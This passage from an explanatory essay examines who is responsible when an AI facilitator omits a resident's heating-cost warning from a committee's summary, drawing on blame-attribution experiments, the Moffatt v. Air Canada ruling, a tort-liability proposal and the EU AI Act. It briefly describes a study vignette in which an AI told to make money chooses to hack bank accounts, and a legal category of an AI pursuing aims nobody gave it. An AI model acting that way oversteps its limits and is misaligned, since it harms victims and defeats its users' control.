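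This shows that somebody should have taken care, but it doesn't show who. Yao (2026) makes the same point about lawsuits in *Acting with AI*, where general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care but doesn't divide the fault between several parties. Another reply is to divide the duties by role in advance. The developer could answer for testing the system and reporting its weaknesses, the council for the instructions and how it uses the result, and the members for what they ratify. Each would then answer for neglecting their task, even if they couldn't have predicted the exact error.

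Assigning roles works only if each party has the information and power its role requires. If the council declared the five volunteers responsible for every error in the AI's recaps, someone would formally be responsible, but the volunteers would be scapegoats. Even if everyone did their part well, the AI could still drop an objection. Nobody would then deserve much blame, but the council could still explain what happened and put it right.

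### Whom people blame

The committee may also have the opposite problem, in which so many parties contributed that it is hard to pick one to hold responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) call this responsibility abundance in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, and ran four studies of how people choose. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that the pair had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story did not indicate which of them had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the employee. In some versions, the participant was the employee.

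| Study and number of participants | Employee | Paired with an AI | Paired with a person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (302) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Study 2 (602), serious harm | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Study 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Study 3 (296) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Study 4 (601) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
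| Study 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, people held the employee more responsible when the other team member was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous, since it works within limits that others set. In the second study, a statistical model linked 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points to perceived autonomy. But participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Beliefs about the AI's mental abilities didn't explain the effect.

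The scale forced people to divide responsibility between two parties. Someone who thought an AI can't be responsible for anything had to move the slider towards the employee, even if they blamed the bank or the software company. The shift is also relative, since participants in the first study who worked with an AI still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility on average. All four studies used the same kind of bank, and the researchers didn't register their predictions in advance.

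In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to rate each party separately, so both could score highly. In one experiment, a user either ordered an AI to hack bank accounts or just told it to make money, in which case the AI chose to hack. In another, the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Each experiment had about 160 participants.

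| What the party did | Blame if human (0 to 100) | Blame if AI (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked on that order | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Only asked for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Was asked for money and chose to hack | 93.9 | 73.8 |

People blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing, by 20 to 40 points. These comparisons used separately recruited groups, and the second experiment's group was older on average (45 versus 38), so differences between participants may explain part of the gap. The comparisons within each group are more reliable. When the AI ordered the hacking and a person carried it out, participants blamed the person more, by 0.73 standard deviations of the difference between their two ratings. When the AI only asked for money, the effect was 1.80. The paper also reports an effect of −0.28 for the matching question about causality, but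 its other statistics imply about 1.8.

Participants didn't always blame an AI less than the person it worked with. When a user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more (73.8 versus 49.7). Carro and Lagnado's stories made clear who had chosen the crime, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause open. People may blame an AI if they can see that it made the harmful choice, and otherwise blame the nearest human.

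Adding parties also changed the ratings. When the story included a developer that had skipped its security tests, people judged the developer to be about as much a cause as the AI, and rated the user lower than participants in the earlier experiment had. When the story split the AI into a language model and a tool that acted on its instructions, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2. A council could therefore influence whom the town blames by how it describes the failure. If it described the software in great detail, people might blame the humans less.

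Neither paper tested facilitation. Forgetting an objection is different from robbing a bank, and a group of five who ratify a statement is different from a single employee or user. Still, the experiments suggest that townspeople would be unlikely to conclude that nobody was responsible. They might instead blame the five members more than the members' control over the AI would justify. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees could be blamed in this way, and recommend recording who could override the AI and which of its outputs were only advice.

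### An airline and its chatbot

Courts have begun to consider whether an organisation can blame its own AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died, relying on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument a remarkable submission. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

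The tribunal found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline was negligent in making it, Moffatt relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The council would have trouble denying that its AI facilitator's words were its own. A recap that omits the main warning about costs could well be misleading, and the members relied on it. As members, they lost no money by doing so, but the town did, and most of its people never read the recap.

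The ruling is also a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow lawyers that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with automated tools programmed in advance. The ruling is best read as an example of how a tribunal may respond when an organisation denies responsibility for its AI.

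### Liability by kind of interaction

Yao proposes a more general way to divide liability in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. The proposal uses Bratman's conditions for acting together to find where a plan shared by a person and an AI broke down, without claiming that the AI has intentions. It then applies the rules courts already use for people who work together.

- If a person controls every step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary product law applies.
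- If a person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, the AI resembles an independent contractor. Yao's example is an agent that a man asked to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and which agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would usually hold the developer, or whoever deployed the system, liable for dangerous means that the user didn't approve.
- If the AI advises and a person acts on the advice, the person resembles a professional who consults a specialist. They have a duty to question the advice, but the AI must show its sources and how uncertain it is. Yao applies this to lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.
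- If the AI pursues an aim that nobody gave it, it resembles an employee who has abandoned the job for purposes of their own. The user is no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable, which means liable even without negligence.

Courts would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. They would check the log for a human goal, a chain of steps connecting it to the harm, permission for the harmful step, and confirmation if that step was high-risk. The AI facilitator dropped Ruth's warning while doing its assigned job of summarising, so it wasn't pursuing an aim of its own. The members then acted on the summary, so advice is the closest category. They had little basis for questioning the draft if it showed no sources and gave no hint that anything was missing, but a good deal more if it listed the messages it had left out.

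Yao's duty to question advice doesn't fit the five volunteers perfectly, because it applies to professionals. It would be harsh to expect the same of volunteers with a month-end deadline. The duty fits the council's own staff better, as they read the statement before anyone spent money. The contractor comparison also suggests that the council should answer for the judgement if it wrote detailed instructions, since it would then have controlled how the AI worked as well as its purpose.

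Yao's proposal concerns American law and is not law anywhere. It would also be hard to bring a tort claim over a disappointing public building, because the claimant would have to show that a breach of duty towards them caused their loss. But Yao does cite one relevant existing law, California's AB 316, which prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a party that controlled the logs and failed to keep them, which would give the council a good reason not to delete its records early.

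### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong. Article 50 requires disclosure, and systems that the Act classifies as high-risk must also meet standards for accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Two of the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III, helping to resolve disputes and influencing votes, sound close to facilitation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets both. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and the guidelines are not strictly binding.

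The dispute category covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also covers AI that does this for arbitrators and similar bodies, but only if the outcome has legal effects for at least one side, which excludes voluntary agreements and non-binding recommendations. The community centre committee is outside the category because it isn't applying the law to a dispute and only gives advice.

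Now suppose Colin claims that the building work ruined his trade, and he and the council agree to let three arbitrators make a binding decision. An AI facilitator that selected and summarised the main arguments for the arbitrators would probably be high-risk, while one that only transcribed the hearing would not. The European Commission also describes an exempt tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft hasn't addressed, without suggesting answers. A similar check might have caught the omission of Ruth's warning.

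The voting category covers systems that are meant to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, and whose output people see directly. It includes local elections and referendums, but not a vote within a five-person committee. If the town held a referendum on the centre, an AI facilitator built to persuade residents to vote a particular way would be high-risk. So would a system that recommended parties or candidates to voters based on their answers to questions.

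A facilitator meant to be neutral would not be high-risk, because the category depends on a system's purpose rather than its effects. This would hold even if unintended steering, like the possible shift away from the women's fund in the charity experiments, changed the result of a referendum. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) also finds it unclear when a general-purpose chatbot with no safeguards on election questions would count as high-risk, which would matter to a council that used an ordinary chatbot as its facilitator.

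Other entries in Annex III may be more relevant to facilitation. One covers AI that evaluates whether people qualify for essential public benefits. An AI facilitator that a panel used to assess individual claims might fall under this entry, and it wouldn't automatically be exempt because people made the final decision.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. According to datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. EPD expects the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026,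 so what counts as high-risk could still change.

### Advice and binding decisions

What the council has to justify also depends on whether the committee's conclusion is binding. If the committee only advises, the council makes the decision and needs reasons of its own. The committee's support for the centre can't be the only reason, because five residents can't tell the council what the building will cost to heat. A proper justification might read: "We expect running costs of £60,000 a year and will pay them from the leisure budget. Two members of the committee doubted this figure, and we explain below why we disagree."

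If the committee's decision is binding, the council no longer has to defend each of the committee's reasons. It must still defend handing over the decision, its choice of members, the question it asked, the information it supplied, and the AI facilitator and its instructions. It also needs the legal power to hand the decision over. Public law differs between countries, but where the law requires a council to decide something itself, promising to obey a committee doesn't remove that duty.

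A council may call a committee advisory when in practice the committee decides. Suppose the council has followed the recommendations of all 12 previous committees, and signs a building contract the day after the latest one votes, without examining the decision itself. The town would then be bound by the committee's vote, even though the process had not been well prepared for a binding decision.

In both cases, using an AI facilitator means the council also has to explain how the statement relates to what the members said. To do this, it needs the links from the statement to the members' messages, the record of challenges and the result of the vote, because saying that the system produced the text doesn't explain the relationship.

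### The missing heating bill

We can apply these duties to the failure at the start of this section. Suppose Ruth wrote on the third day that her old centre had spent £30,000 a year on heating. The AI left this figure out of four recaps and the final draft. The members received the draft on Thursday evening and ratified it on Friday. The council budgeted £10,000 for heating without getting an estimate, and the centre closed after its second winter.

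| Party | What it owed | Records that would show whether it did this |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests of how often recaps omit objections, an honest report of the results, and notice of any change to the model | Test results, messages to the council, the model version in the log |
| Council | Suitable instructions, time to review the draft, a way to challenge it, and its own estimate of running costs | Dated instructions, the timetable, the log of challenges, budget papers |
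| Members | A careful reading of the draft, and an objection if they noticed something missing | Their messages and challenges, the time they received the draft, their votes |

The AI facilitator isn't in the table because it had no obligations to anyone. Its recaps and drafts are evidence of what happened, and the people who built and used it have to answer for them.

On these facts, the council has the most to answer for. It needed a heating estimate whether or not it had a committee, and it gave the members only one night to check the draft. But the members had Ruth's original message in the chat, and Ruth was the person most likely to notice it was missing from the draft. They should be willing to explain why they ratified the statement, but it would be unfair to hold five unpaid residents to the standard expected of the town's accountants.

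If the developer knew that its recaps omitted one in six minority objections and told the council they were complete, much of the blame would move to the developer. If the developer gave a clear warning and the council kept it from the members, that blame would move back to the council. If the members had a week to review the draft and a list of everything it left out, they had access to Ruth's warning when they ratified it. If the centre closed because fuel prices tripled, its failure wouldn't show that anyone had neglected a duty.

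The records show what went wrong more clearly than whether it changed the result. An auditor could replay the final recap with and without an added instruction to keep every objection, to see whether the council's instructions were part of the problem. But no replay can show how Tomasz would have voted if the recap had mentioned heating. He could say, but he would be answering after the centre had closed. This uncertainty might defeat a claim for compensation, but the council would still have to change the instructions before its next committee meets.
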